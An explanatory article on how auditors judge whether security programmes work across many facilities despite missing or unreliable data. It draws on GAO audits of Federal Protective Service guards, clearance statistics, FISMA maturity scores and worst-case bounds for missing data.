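# Verifying that security programmes work across many facilities when performance data are incomplete

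## What does it mean to verify that security works, and why are the data incomplete?

A security programme is the set of rules, people, equipment and procedures an organisation uses to protect its sites or assets. Verifying one means gathering enough evidence to judge whether it gives the protection its owners intend. An inspector can check a single building by walking the perimeter, trying the doors and watching the guards for a week. An inspector responsible for hundreds or thousands of buildings must judge the whole programme after visiting some, reading reports from others and hearing nothing from the rest.

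The Federal Protective Service (FPS), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, protects about 9,000 federal buildings and oversees some 13,000 contract guards at roughly 2,500 of them. The guards cost almost $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2024. The fullest recent public account of their work is *Federal Protective Service* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. GAO's investigators tested the guards at 14 buildings.

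### A locked door at 100 sites

Suppose an organisation runs 100 sites, each with a storeroom that only certain staff may enter. Its rule is that the storeroom door stays locked and opens only with a staff card. The door is a control, meaning one specific safeguard within the programme. An auditor can check whether the control is well designed, properly installed and used correctly each day, and it can pass one of these checks but fail another. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* defines each kind of failure.

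A design deficiency exists when the organisation lacks a necessary control, or has one that would miss its objective even if everybody used it as intended. If card readers still accept the cards of people who left years ago, the fault is in the design and is probably present at all 100 sites. An implementation deficiency exists when the design is sound but a site has not put it into service correctly, for example because a card reader has not been installed or connected. Operating effectiveness concerns how the control is used once it is in place. Auditors look at whether staff applied it consistently and at the relevant times, and whether the people responsible had the competence and authority to do so. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2006), a study of how organisations measure the protection of their buildings, gives an example from the gambling industry, in which a site with a sophisticated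 card-access system is still vulnerable because someone props the door open.

The order of the questions matters because a control that is badly designed or not installed cannot operate effectively. An auditor who finds a design fault therefore already knows a good deal about daily use. But a well-designed control installed at every site can still fail in use, for example when doors are left open on a warm afternoon.

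The questions also differ greatly in how much work they take to answer. One reading of the specification may settle the design question for every site. Checking installation takes a visit to each site, but the answer probably holds for months. Evidence about security is usually thinnest for daily use. Over a year, 100 doors make 36,500 door-days, and a single visit to every site observes 100 of them, under 0.3 per cent. Those 100 may not be typical either if staff know the inspector is coming.

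The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for federal computer systems. Its *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) says that an assessment should determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The last phrase covers controls that work as intended but don't prevent the loss, as when every door is locked and thieves enter through a window. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) adds that assessment is not about checklists or "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits".

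### Outputs, outcomes and the attacker

An output measure counts what a programme does. OMB's *Overview* (2025), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget's performance instructions to federal agencies, gives the number of inspections completed as an example. An outcome is the result the programme exists to produce. For the storeroom, locks fitted and door checks carried out are outputs, while an outcome measure would be the share of test intruders the doors kept out.

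FPS guards show how far outputs and outcomes can diverge. From fiscal year 2020 through 2023, they caught more than 750,000 prohibited items at building entrances. Over the same years, FPS ran covert tests, in which authorised testers try to get past a control unannounced, and guards missed the item in about half of them. In GAO's own tests, guards found the item in 14 of 27 attempts. The number of items caught rises with the number of visitors and with what they carry, even if the guards are no better at finding prohibited items. OMB accepts outputs as indicators of performance, but it wants evidence that they track outcomes, or at least a clear argument that they should.

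Even an outcome measure means little unless we know who the attacker is. A lock that stops a curious visitor may not stop a thief with a crowbar, and it won't stop a disgruntled employee with a valid card. GAO's 27 tests used only visitors whose bags contained a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife, so they provide no detection rate for guns or explosives. GAO had tested a much more dangerous intruder in 2009, when its investigators carried bomb components past FPS guards. Some regulators therefore define the attacker's numbers, tools and tactics in a written design basis threat.

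Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show that a computer system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. The same seems to hold for doors. A tester who gets into a storeroom has shown that the control failed, but if a hundred testers fail to get in, a method that none of them tried might still work. If a claim names the attacker it covers, testers can try to refute it, and repeated failures to do so are some evidence for it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) builds a philosophy of security on this pattern, in which claims improve through counterexamples much as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's account. On that view, assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim, comes in degrees and is open to revision.

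### How data go missing

The data problems OMB lists could affect any public programme: imprecise measurement, incomplete data, inconsistent collection, and collection too infrequent to act on. Security programmes have all of these, and they also face adversaries who try to leave no trace and owners who have good reasons to keep secrets. It helps to ask whether more effort would close each gap, because some gaps would remain.

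Many sites never receive a visit. FPS carried out 529 internal covert tests from 2020 through 2023. Even if each test had taken place at a different building, they would have reached about a fifth of the roughly 2,500 buildings with guards. More money and inspectors would close this gap, but FPS has been short of oversight staff for years. If inspectors can't visit every site, they can choose a sample that supports conclusions about the sites they did not visit.

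Some events are never recorded, such as a storeroom door left open over lunch or a guard post left empty for an hour. In 2018 FPS deployed an electronic Post Tracking System to verify remotely, in real time, that a qualified guard was at each post, but six years later the official record was still the paper system it should have replaced. People can also have reasons to leave things out. One security official told GAO in 2006 that staff may hesitate to report an incident when they have a target to reduce incidents, and several organisations worried that performance data could expose them to liability. Automatic logs and better incentives would fill this gap from now on, but they cannot recover events that have already gone unrecorded.

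Other records exist but are wrong. GAO found that FPS had recorded similar outcomes of similar covert tests as a "pass" in some cases and a "fail" in others, and that a test's label did not always match its written description. The testing manual required staff to write a description but included no way to keep descriptions consistent or complete. Clear guidance and routine checks improve new records, and careful review can correct some old ones. GAO's auditors reviewed the documentation for all 529 tests and excluded 41, including some where the description contradicted the stated result or had too little detail to show that a test had taken place.

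An attack that succeeds unnoticed leaves no record. FPS guards caught 750,000 items, but there is no count of the items they missed, such as a knife that a visitor carried past a guard. If guards caught real items only as often as test items, they missed about another 750,000. That is a guess, since ordinary visitors may hide things less carefully than testers do, and searching FPS's files could not settle it. Better sensors would reveal some of these events. Covert tests avoid the problem because the testers know how many attempts they made. Attacks that guards deterred are even harder to count, and officials who spoke to GAO in 2006 said deterrence could not be measured.

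Other results exist but are not public. GAO's 2025 audit is the public version of a report that it issued in January 2025 as "law-enforcement sensitive", with the sensitive details removed. In slides for a security industry summit, GAO (2025) offered a restricted report to federal employees who asked for a copy. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the buildings that failed would help an attacker. More inspection would not help outside readers, who need either permission to see the results or a trustworthy person who has seen them.

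Last, some events are too rare to show whether security works. One panellist at a symposium that GAO drew on for *Homeland Security* (2004) noted that 70 of more than 2,000 publicly reported terrorist incidents since 1970 had targeted buildings. That is about two a year worldwide, while the US government alone owned or leased more than 450,000 buildings in 2006. Almost any one of those buildings would go ten years without an attack, whether its guards were good or bad. More diligence cannot produce the missing data, so auditors can only use substitutes, such as mock attacks, or thefts and petty intrusions that happen often enough to compare.

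### Who looks, and what they can see

The site operator runs the controls across the site every day and sees more than anyone else, including near misses that are never reported. But the operator also has the most to lose from a bad result. This is the problem with self-assessments, in which organisations rate their own compliance with a standard.

An internal auditor works for the same organisation but outside the unit under review. At one financial firm in GAO's 2006 study, each business line reviewed its own buildings, senior security officials read the monthly reports, and a central audit department checked that the reviews had been done properly. Internal auditors can usually see any internal record, but they answer to the same top management as the people who wrote it. In US federal departments, inspectors general play a similar role with more independence.

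Operators and auditors can draw different conclusions from the same records. GovExec's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024) reported that after the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general criticised FPS's oversight of its guards, the department replied that deficient visits to guard posts made up less than 1 per cent of all visits in the data and that the audit misrepresented the overall picture. That proportion is relevant, but it is reassuring only if the records of the other visits would have shown any faults that existed, and FPS's covert-test records give little reason to assume so.

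A paid outside assessor is a firm, often hired by the operator, that rates the operator against a standard. It brings experience of other clients but can assess only what its contract covers, on the days the contract allows. A regulator sets requirements and may inspect and punish. It can compare all the sites under its authority, but usually relies on occasional visits and the operators' own reports. Some bodies with regulatory duties have very little capacity to check compliance. The Interagency Security Committee, which writes the security standards for civilian federal buildings, was also responsible for ensuring compliance with them, and GAO reported in 2004 that it had one full-time staff member.

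A national audit office such as GAO is separate from both the operator and the regulator, and can compare an agency's records with its own tests. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* mentions that its analysts attest to their independence every two weeks. However, GAO does not have a continuous presence. The FPS audit lasted from September 2023 to January 2025, and its 14 buildings were a non-generalisable sample: GAO picked them by judgement and could not project the results statistically to the other 2,500.

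### Sufficient, appropriate evidence

Auditors need a rule for deciding when partial evidence is enough. In the United States, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) sets that rule for auditors of government programmes. The current edition applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. Under GAO's *Requirements* on evidence, auditors must obtain "sufficient, appropriate evidence to provide a reasonable basis" for their findings and conclusions.

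Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the finding is reasonable. A greater risk of a wrong conclusion calls for more and better evidence. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, and it has three parts. Evidence is relevant if it bears logically on the question, valid if it represents what it is meant to represent, and reliable if it gives consistent results when somebody checks it. Ten thousand photographs of new locks are relevant to whether the locks were installed but barely relevant to whether people use them every day. A log of door openings is not valid evidence of who went in if staff lend each other their cards. If two inspectors look at the same door on the same morning and record different things, their forms are not reliable. GAO states that a large volume of evidence does not make up for weakness in any of these.

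GAO also roughly ranks evidence by reliability. Direct observation is generally more reliable than indirect evidence, originals are more reliable than copies, and a knowledgeable, unbiased third party is more reliable than the management under audit. Auditors who rely on an operator's figures should find out what the operator did to check them. Applying this guidance takes judgment, and the same data can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

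This standard can lead to two verdicts that look alike in a headline, that a control was ineffective or that its effectiveness cannot be determined. Suppose auditors arrive unannounced at 20 of the 100 sites and find eight storeroom doors propped open. They have a criterion (the door stays locked), a condition (it was not) and first-hand evidence, so they can report that the control was ineffective at those eight sites. Now suppose the operator cannot produce door logs for another 60 sites, and the auditors have visited none of them. The auditors have no basis for reporting either failure or success there, so they should report that effectiveness cannot be determined. OMB's *Data-Driven Performance and Strategic Reviews* (2025) allows the same answer when agencies review their own progress, with a separate heading for objectives on which there is not enough information to tell.

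"Cannot be determined" is a separate result from pass or fail, and it calls for a different remedy. Staff can fix a propped door by closing it, but if a log is missing, someone has to start keeping one. Under GAO's standards, auditors whose evidence falls short can look for independent corroboration, narrow the question to one the evidence can answer, or publish the conclusion with its limits stated. They can also report the gap itself as a finding, which makes sense if the operator's rules required those logs.

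In the FPS audit, GAO discarded 41 bad cases and judged the remaining 488 reliable enough to describe how many covert tests FPS had run and how they turned out, so it could report that guards missed about half the prohibited items. It judged the same records not reliable enough to say what types of test FPS had conducted or which items the testers had carried. In three of its four recommendations, GAO asked FPS to collect better test data and use them, and the department agreed to all four.

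## What can an auditor conclude when the records are unreliable or missing?

GAO's auditors could report the results of FPS's covert tests but not the types of test FPS had run, although both sets of data came from the same database. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide to basing findings on computer data supplied by others, explains how auditors can judge some of a database's contents reliable enough to report and others not. An auditor who attributes figures to an agency still has to check them.

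GAO calls data reliable if they apply to the audit's question and are sufficiently complete and accurate. Data are complete if the relevant records and fields are present and filled in, and accurate if they match what happened. Consistency also matters, particularly for a programme with many sites. If staff in different offices interpret the data-entry rules differently, the combined data can be unreliable even though every office tried to record its data correctly.

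### How auditors test a set of records

Suppose the operator of the 100 storerooms hands over a spreadsheet of monthly door checks for the past year. It should have 1,200 rows but has 1,140, of which 1,100 read "locked". How closely the auditors should check the spreadsheet depends on how much their finding relies on it, what other evidence they have and how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. If it is the only evidence that the doors stay locked, they should check it closely.

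Auditors usually start by talking to the people who enter and manage the data. They ask who checks the doors, who records the results, and whether anyone's bonus depends on them. GAO warns that staff incentives and performance measures can bias what people enter. Officials may also overrate their own data, so auditors read the manuals, the training material and any earlier reviews. A system that records the state of a lock automatically needs less checking than one in which a supervisor types free text at the end of the month.

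Auditors next test the data. They compare the number of rows with the expected total, which here reveals 60 missing checks, and look for duplicates, impossible dates and values that are odd for their place or time. They might find one inspector recorded as checking doors at two sites 300 miles apart within the same hour. These tests catch entries that cannot be true, but they won't catch a supervisor who types "locked" every month, at a sensible hour, without leaving the office.

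Tracing records to source documents, such as signed inspection sheets, may catch that supervisor. Auditors who trace spreadsheet rows back to the sheets find rows that are wrong or that nobody should have entered, while those who trace sheets to the spreadsheet find checks that never reached it. With a large enough random sample, they can estimate the error rate for the whole file. In one of the guide's examples, GAO traced 40 randomly drawn Department of Education records to their source documents. GAO also compared the department's list of school closures with news reports to test whether the list was complete. But the paper may be as false as the spreadsheet, and if staff type straight into the system there is no paper to check.

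The auditors then decide whether the data are sufficiently reliable for their purpose, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. Reliability is undetermined when, for instance, they had no access to the source or somebody deleted the original files. Each judgement applies to a particular use of the data, not to the whole database. In an audit of duty-free cigarette sales on the Mexican border, GAO had export records for 18,504 transactions, but many of the unit prices were far too low to be plausible, and median prices frequently doubled or halved from one year to the next, even at the same port. GAO decided not to use the records to describe the value or quantity of cigarettes sold. It did use them to describe how the stores filed their export information, because the bad entries showed problems with the filing.

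Flawed data can also support a weaker claim. Coast Guard officials told GAO that most projects on one of their construction backlogs had no cost estimate yet, so GAO reported that clearing the backlogs would cost "at least $2.6 billion". The wording is sound because the missing estimates can only add to the total. Similarly, an incomplete log of door checks gives a minimum number of propped-open doors, but not a minimum share, since the missing entries may be mostly locked doors.

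GAO's *Federal Facility Security* (2017) used the government's property data only for a broad overview, such as the figure of about 113,000 civilian federal buildings. GAO judged the data reliable enough for that purpose despite known problems in how agencies collected them. For some questions, there were no data to test. The Forest Service and the Agricultural Research Service did not collect and analyse information on whether their sites had put recommended security measures in place. GAO reported this gap as a finding and recommended better monitoring.

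### The Federal Protective Service's records

For the FPS audit, GAO read the test records, ran electronic checks for obvious errors and put its questions to FPS officials. It excluded 41 of the 529 records. Some had contradictory or thin descriptions, and some covered other types of covert test, when GAO wanted only those in which someone tried to smuggle a prohibited item past a guard.

The verdict on the other 488 was probably split because establishing a test's outcome takes less detail than establishing its type. A short description usually shows whether the guard found the item, but it must include more detail to show what the item was and how the tester hid it, and the descriptions varied a great deal. The inconsistent pass and fail labels may have a similar cause. GAO found tests in which the guard found the item but then failed to notify officials, which one tester might have called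 a pass and another a fail.

FPS's database also has a "reason for failure" column. More than 80 per cent of the 488 cases were marked "human factor", about 15 per cent "training/process/technique", 1 per cent "equipment" and 0.4 per cent, or about two cases, "policy/post orders". These add up to over 96 per cent, although guards had found the item in about half the tests. Either testers also entered a reason for failure after successes, or the percentages refer only to failures. An auditor who checked only for blanks would have found the column nearly complete. But when GAO read the descriptions behind "human factor", it found faulty equipment, badly done secondary searches and other specific causes. FPS officials agreed that the label was too broad to help prevent future failures.

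The vague entries affected the training guards received. After guards missed improvised explosive devices in FPS's tests, some received training in detecting explosives, which fits the failure, but others received training in screening sensitive areas of the body or retook the whole course on prohibited items. FPS had left the choice to the guard companies until August 2023, when it began to review their plans.

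The Post Tracking System, which FPS built to replace paper sign-in sheets, did worse. When FPS tested it against its requirements in April 2022, it failed 782 of 1,487 tasks, a total that counts some tasks more than once because they appeared in several test cases. The failed tasks included recording when a guard left a post and alerting FPS to an empty one. Officials told GAO in January 2025 that they had resolved most of the problems but supplied no supporting documents, and GAO reported both the claim and the lack of documents. During GAO's own covert tests, FPS could not use the system to identify the guards on duty. Staff loaded its data by hand from other systems, weekly or monthly, and transfer errors could mark qualified guards as unqualified. Although 61 of 92 guard contracts required the system, no contractor could use it as the official record.

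Without a reliable record of which guards were at which posts, an auditor cannot settle disputes about empty posts. The Social Security Administration, a tenant in many of the buildings, estimated that guards had been missing from its posts for about 15,000 hours over three years. FPS officials said that open posts made up less than 1 per cent of contracted hours. Both can be true, because if 13,000 guards each work about 2,000 hours a year, 1 per cent is 260,000 hours a year.

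FPS had still not fixed the test data by May 2026. According to GAO, FPS promised in a memo to document, analyse and track all covert-test results, but did not explain how it would keep them consistent, accurate and complete, or who would analyse them. All four of GAO's recommendations remained open.

### Checking one source against another

GAO's 27 tests produced 14 detections (52 per cent), which GAO called consistent with FPS's own results. The agreement is useful evidence because the two sources have different weaknesses. FPS's records are numerous but carelessly kept, and the agency under audit wrote them. GAO ran few tests, at buildings it chose by judgement, but its investigators carried the bags and saw what happened. If FPS staff had recorded many failures as passes, GAO's detection rate should have been well below theirs.

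The match doesn't show that the two rates are the same. With only 27 tests, 14 detections would be unsurprising if the true rate were 40 or 65 per cent. The tests also differed, since FPS's included explosive devices and GAO's did not, so the match may be partly luck. Agreement between totals also doesn't mean the individual records are correct. If ten passes are recorded as failures and ten failures as passes, the errors cancel out in the total, but both sets of guards get the wrong follow-up.

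Unreliable records also weaken comparisons over time. GAO reported in 2010 that guards had found the item in 18 of 53 internal FPS tests, or 34 per cent. The rise since then to about half may only mean that the tests became easier. Results depend heavily on what the testers carry and how they hide it, and GAO would not rely on those fields in the recent records.

An auditor can learn more from sources that disagree than from sources that agree. In one example from GAO's guide, the Department of Veterans Affairs' contract database showed much less spending than a government-wide database. GAO matched individual contracts across the two and traced almost all of the difference to one programme for buying medicines. The department's database was reliable enough to describe other contracts, and GAO recommended that the department start recording the missing orders.

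### Worst-case bounds

When some cases are missing, people usually drop them and report the rate among the rest. It is safer to ask how high and how low the true rate could be, whatever the missing cases contain. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this approach, calls the answers worst-case bounds, because they rest on no assumptions about the missing data. The arithmetic comes from splitting the overall rate into two parts:

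overall rate = (rate among seen cases × share seen) + (rate among unseen cases × share unseen)

The records supply everything needed to calculate the overall rate except the rate among unseen cases, which must lie between 0 and 100 per cent. Setting that rate to 0 per cent gives the lower bound on the overall rate, and setting it to 100 per cent gives the upper bound.

GAO reported only that FPS's guards detected the item about half the time, so this example assumes 244 detections in the 488 usable records. If the guards missed the item in all 41 excluded cases, they found it in 244 of 529, or 46 per cent. If they found it in all 41, they found it in 285 of 529, or 54 per cent. So "about half" holds whatever happened in the excluded tests. The true range is narrower, because some of the 41 were not tests of this type and don't belong in the total.

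This calculation assumes the 488 recorded results are correct. Auditors who doubt some of them can widen the range. If up to 24 results, about 5 per cent, might be wrong in either direction, the bounds become roughly 42 and 58 per cent. Tracing a random sample of the results to independent evidence would give a good estimate of how many errors to allow for.

Suppose that inspectors have visited 4,600 of 12,500 sites, roughly the scale of US inspections of defence contractors, and found 460 deficient, or 10 per cent of those visited. The overall rate could be anywhere from about 4 per cent (460 of 12,500), if all 7,900 unvisited sites are sound, to about 67 per cent (8,360 of 12,500), if all of them are deficient. The inspectors have done far more work than FPS's testers but know far less about the overall rate, because they have no result for 63 per cent of their sites, while FPS has no result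 for 8 per cent of its records.

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of cases missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that for ratings on a scale from 1 to M, the gap for the average is M − 1 times the share missing. If inspectors rate sites from 1 to 5 and half the ratings are missing, the bounds on the average are two points apart. The paper also proves that these bounds are the tightest the data alone can justify.

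Filling gaps in the records narrows the range. In the example, every 125 additional sites that inspectors visit narrow it by one percentage point. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help because, as Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, a larger sample brings more missing observations as well as more observations. A programme with ten times as many sites would have a range just as wide if inspectors still reached only 37 per cent of them.

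Whether such a wide range is useful depends on the question. A range of 4 to 67 per cent shows that more than 2 per cent of sites are deficient, so if the regulator's limit is 2 per cent, the auditor can conclude that it has been exceeded. If the limit is 20 per cent, the auditor cannot determine compliance, and the range shows how much uncertainty remains. Some statisticians have found such ranges too wide to be useful. William Cochran helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he held this view.

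### Which assumptions narrow the range?

To get a narrower answer from the same data, auditors have to assume something about the cases they didn't see. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The strongest common assumption is that data are missing at random, meaning that whether a case is missing has nothing to do with its result. This assumption turns the range into a single figure, 10 per cent in the example. Anyone who quotes the rate among visited sites as the rate for all sites has made it, perhaps without noticing. Manski thinks it is rarely credible for data that researchers merely observe. Security auditors have particular reasons to doubt it, because inspectors tend to choose sites for a reason and badly run sites are more likely to lose their logs.

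Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range of possible results a good deal. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024), written with medical trials in mind, does this by assuming a direction, for example that sicker patients are less likely to have complete data. It also considers a cap on the share of cases that are missing for reasons connected with their result. In its worked example, even a generous cap of 80 per cent tightened the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) sorts missing cases by cause. In its survey of HIV in Malawi, it treats results as missing at random if staff had been careless or people had moved away during the survey, and keeps worst-case bounds for the rest.

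For the 12,500 sites, assumptions like these give the following ranges.

| Assumption about the 7,900 unvisited sites | Share of all sites deficient | When an auditor could defend it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% to 67% | Always |
| They are no worse than the visited sites | 4% to 10% | Inspectors went to the riskiest sites first, and past results show that their risk ranking works |
| They are no better than the visited sites | 10% to 67% | Operators with something to hide could put off a visit |
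| Their deficiency rate is at most double | 4% to 16% | First visits to long-neglected sites have stayed within that limit |
| Inspectors missed 5,900 by chance and 2,000 because the operator put them off | 8% to 24% | Scheduling records give the reason for each site |
| They are missing at random | 10% | Inspectors drew the sites to visit by lot |

The second and third rows contradict each other, but the same 4,600 inspections are compatible with both. The auditor can't tell from the results which is right, and so has to find out how the inspectors chose their sites. If they followed an untested risk ranking, the auditor can't rely on the assumption in either row.

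Auditors can often replace the assumption with a small amount of new evidence. Suppose they draw 200 of the unvisited sites by lot, inspect them all and find 30 deficient, or 15 per cent. That suggests about 1,185 deficient sites among the 7,900 and an overall rate of about 13 per cent, subject to sampling error, which a confidence interval measures. For this question, those 200 visits are more informative than several thousand more visits to sites that inspectors picked by habit. The auditors need results from the whole sample, because if 50 of the 200 operators refuse entry, they have a missing-data problem again, though a smaller one.

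### Security clearances

Bounds deal with missing results, but a programme's figures can also be wrong even when they are complete and plausible. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined the data that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) uses to oversee how US agencies vet people for access to secrets. More than 100 agencies do this vetting, and ODNI requires them to report on it every quarter. GAO used individual case files to recalculate 305 statistics that seven agencies had reported for one quarter of 2024. Together, these agencies must report on over 90 per cent of clearance holders. GAO found that 118 of the statistics were inaccurate and another 73 were incomplete, a total of 63 per cent.

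The figures ODNI watched most closely, on how long clearances take, were among the least accurate, with 36 of 42 wrong. One mistake in method caused 30 of the 36 errors. ODNI's targets covered the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Its rule was to drop the 10 per cent of cases that took longest from start to finish, then average each phase over the remaining cases. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations, instead dropped the slowest 10 per cent separately for each phase.

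Suppose ten people apply, and the opening phase takes 20 days for nine of them and 120 for the tenth. The tenth person's later phases go quickly, so someone else is slowest overall. ODNI's rule drops that other person, and the opening phase averages 31 days. DCSA's method drops the 120-day case from that phase, and the average is 20. The error can only make a phase look faster, because no other choice of nine cases gives a lower average. It reduced the General Services Administration's reported opening phase from 36 days to 28. DCSA used the method from fiscal year 2020 before correcting it for fiscal year 2025, and the figures went into public progress reports during that time.

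Simple checks would have exposed some of the other faults. Agencies must enter the number of clearance holders in two places on ODNI's form, and five of the seven agencies entered different numbers. The National Capital Planning Commission had submitted nothing, and an official there told GAO that ODNI had never informed it of the requirement. ODNI said it looked for anomalies and left accuracy to the agencies, but officials at most of the seven said they had received no feedback on their data.

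GAO asked ODNI to adopt a proper process for checking the figures. ODNI replied that it lacked the infrastructure and expertise for audits, and that making agencies follow data guidance would be difficult and costly. GAO accepted the second point in part and now recommended that ODNI monitor whether agencies follow the guidance, rather than ensure that they do. The data on continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks to flag problems with people who already hold clearances, were also poor. None of the reported average times for resolving an alert was both accurate and complete. In September 2026, Jamison reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that contractors were still pressing DCSA for figures on how it handles these alerts.

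GAO compared reported totals with case files, but acknowledged that it could not compare the case files with what had happened. If an agency had carried out 25 investigations and its files listed 10, GAO would have counted a reported total of 10 as accurate.

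## Which measures show whether a programme protects its sites?

Accurate records help an auditor only if they measure the right thing. The operator of the 100 storerooms could correctly report that 96 sites passed the annual checklist, that staff made 1,200 door checks, that thieves broke in three times, and that an assessor gave its security management 3 out of 5 for maturity. The auditor still wouldn't know how likely the doors are to stop a thief. The share of test intruders that the doors kept out would be a much better guide, but organisations collect such outcome measures less often.

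### The demand for outcome measures

For its 2006 study of facility protection, GAO interviewed casino companies and financial firms, which it expected to have good measures, along with state, local and foreign governments. Fewer than a quarter had developed any performance measures for protecting their buildings, and some of those that had were still learning by trial and error. One financial firm first counted all alarms, then only those that a guard had to answer in person, because that number gave it more information about how staff worked with the equipment.

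US federal agencies mostly had output measures, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had no security performance measures. FPS had four. Three were the share of new security equipment installed on schedule, the share of equipment and guards that performed as intended when FPS tested them (about 92 per cent), and the average time officers took to respond to a call (about 17.5 minutes). The fourth, a "facility security index", combined the results of the other three, although GAO's report listed it as an outcome measure. FPS could therefore have scored well on the index in a year with major thefts. The response times also covered only calls between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., so a slow response to a night-time burglary would not have affected the average.

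Even good outcome measures are hard to interpret. Several officials told GAO that they could not tell whether their own work had caused a change in the number of incidents. An Australian official pointed out that breaches at a site may rise because somebody is targeting it, not because its security is poor. Another Australian agency used a computer model to estimate how extra spending would change a site's risk rating, given the guards and locks already there. When one site asked for a perimeter fence, the model indicated that its guards and alarm already managed the risk. This is a sensible way to decide which sites need fences, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about how well guards and alarms work.

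GAO recommended that the Interagency Security Committee, which sets the standards for civilian federal buildings, issue guidance on measuring performance, particularly outcomes. The committee did so in 2009, and GAO closed all three of its recommendations as implemented. Closing them meant that the guidance existed, but not necessarily that agencies then measured outcomes.

### What agencies must measure now

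*The Risk Management Process* (Interagency Security Committee, 2024) lists measuring performance as the last of five steps for protecting a building. Agencies must run a measurement programme linked to their goals. A building's security provider must document the results of its tests of controls and give them to the officials responsible for the building. The committee suggests measures but lets each agency choose, so an agency could probably comply with output measures alone.

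The suggested input measures count the resources a programme uses, such as staff and money. The suggested outputs include the number of risk assessments completed compared with the number planned, and the share of recommended improvements that are funded and working. The outcomes include fewer thefts and an acceptable risk rating at every site. The line between outputs and outcomes is blurred. The committee gives changes in risk ratings over time as an example of an output, while GAO's 2006 report listed a change in risk rating as an outcome. The committee's label seems safer, because an assessor's rating may improve as soon as a building gets more guards, before anyone knows whether they catch more intruders.

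The committee monitors compliance through a yearly questionnaire, described in *Compliance Policy and Compliance Benchmarks* (2025). Agencies rate themselves, mostly from 1 to 5, on questions such as how far they have got with a testing programme and how often a building's officials receive test results. The answers can show that an agency has no testing programme, but not whether its locks work, because the benchmarks "do not assess the application of individual countermeasures", the committee's term for controls. The scale is also coarse, since a department with 1,300 buildings would choose "67–99%" whether one building lacked a risk assessment or 400 did. The committee verifies some agencies' answers, choosing the agencies according to risk.

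### Maturity scores

Information security has more uniform measures. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires each agency's inspector general to evaluate its information security programme every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General (2026) describes 20 core and five supplemental metrics for fiscal year 2025, divided among ten domains. Inspectors general rate each metric at a maturity level from 1 to 5. At Level 1 staff improvise, at Level 2 the agency has written policies, and at Level 3 staff follow them consistently. At Level 4 the agency also measures how well the policies work, and at Level 5 it keeps improving them. A programme normally counts as effective at Level 4 or above, although guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) lets inspectors general call one effective at a lower level.

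FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'* reported that inspectors general rated 18 of 23 large civilian agencies not effective in 2021 and 15 in 2022. Agencies also fell short in fiscal year 2026. The Peace Corps stayed at Level 2, according to MeriTalk's *Peace Corps IG Finds Cyber Weaknesses in 9 of 10 Security Domains*. MeriTalk's *SBA OIG Finds Cyber Risk Tracking Gaps; Agency Plans Fixes* reported that the Small Business Administration reached Level 3 overall and Level 5 for incident response, but that one of the five systems its inspector general sampled had gone more than four years without its annual security assessment.

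The scores are most useful when the inspector general reports them separately. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026* reports that the tax service scored 4.0 for governing security, responding to incidents and recovering from them, 3.0 for identifying risks and for detecting attacks, and 2.6 for protecting systems. A simple average of the six scores would be 3.4, which would hide a serious weakness in protection. Six of the seven systems that auditors sampled had critical vulnerabilities that staff had not fixed within the required 30 days. An average also treats the step from Level 2 to Level 3 as equal to the step from Level 3 to Level 4, which the scale does not guarantee.

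Agencies object to the ratings on several grounds. FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees* reported that VA rejected the findings of its fiscal 2025 audit and all 19 recommendations, partly on the grounds that the audit was "a snapshot in time" and VA manages its security continuously. The objection has some force for software flaws, which change daily. It is weaker for the finding that VA had not consistently disabled former users' accounts, because that is a pattern over time. According to FEDweek, agencies and inspectors general also told GAO that some of the metrics were not useful. ExecutiveGov reported that GAO wanted the metrics to take more account of risk and agency size. For example, the Peace Corps, with a budget of $410.5 million, faces the same Level 4 threshold as the IRS, which collected nearly $5.3 trillion.

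A maturity score can show that an agency lacks a process or neglects it. But inspectors mostly rate how the agency manages security, so a high score is only indirect evidence that an attacker would fail. For some metrics, CISA's guidance suggests using evidence from penetration tests, in which authorised testers try to break into computer systems. Scores based on these tests reflect more directly whether an attack would succeed.

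### Veterans' hospitals

VA runs more than 1,300 medical facilities for 9 million veterans. GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) examined the figures VA uses to manage security at these facilities and compared them with the results of covert tests.

VA inspects its police stations every three years and accredits those that score at least 75 per cent. By August 2025 it had accredited 132 of 139 stations. Inspectors use a checklist that covers training records, handguns, body cameras, protective vests, and whether officers filled in every required field of their incident reports. An inspector can find a missing vest this way but learns little about whether an officer would notice a knife.

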